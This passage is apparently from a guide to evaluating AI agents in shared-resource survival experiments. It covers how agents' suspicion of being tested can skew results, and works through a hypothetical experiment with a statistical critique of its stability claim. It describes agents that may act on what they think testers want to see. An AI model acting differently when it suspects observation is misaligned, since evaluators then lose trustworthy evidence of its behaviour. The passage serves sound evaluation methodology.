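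Suspicion is a particular problem in experiments with danger because a sudden energy shortage or a threat of shutdown can look staged. Agents may therefore suspect a test more often in the dangerous condition than in the calm one, and part of the difference in behaviour would then come from suspicion. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds that its assigned characters grew more suspicious during a conversation, and that the most sceptical character voiced suspicion most. Testers should therefore record suspicion separately for each condition, role and stage of the run. They could also tell some groups that the test measures cooperation and others that it measures survival. If the groups' results differ greatly, they are a poor guide to what the agents would do without a hint.

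### A worked verdict

Suppose a company reports an experiment with ten groups, each with five copies of the same model. The groups share an energy supply for 60 rounds, a length stated in the prompt. After round 30 the supply falls by half and stays there. Eight groups reach the end, and software faults stop the other two in round 40. No group collapses, and 47 of the 50 agents are still active when their runs stop. The company concludes that its agents cooperate stably under prolonged danger.

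Agents kept giving energy to one another after the cut, but almost stopped in the last five rounds. Total output fell to 45% of its earlier level. The three lost agents belonged to the same group and never asked for help. The share of agents' notes that mentioned a possible test rose from 10% before the cut to 40% afterwards.

Some of these results are encouraging. With half the energy, output could reach at most about 50% of its earlier level, so the groups achieved about 90% of what was possible. Sharing also continued for about 25 rounds under harder conditions.

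The evidence for stability is much weaker. Only eight groups completed the dangerous period, so the true collapse rate over those 30 rounds could be as high as 31%. Counting the 47 surviving agents individually doesn't lower that limit, because they aren't independent. The gifts may have stopped because agents knew the end was near or because their reserves were running out, and these explanations have opposite implications for a longer run. The three lost agents may have been unable to organise a rescue or may have expected a refusal. Automating requests could help show which. The rise in suspicion means some agents may have been responding to what they thought the company wanted to see.

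The company can fairly conclude that copies of this model, under this prompt, kept sharing for about 25 rounds after a lasting cut in supply. It never restored the supply, so it has no evidence about recovery. It also had no groups without the cut, so it can't tell how much difference the danger made. To claim that fewer than 5% of groups would collapse over the same period, it would need 59 completed runs with no collapses. It should also hide the length of the run from the agents and include partners that use other models.
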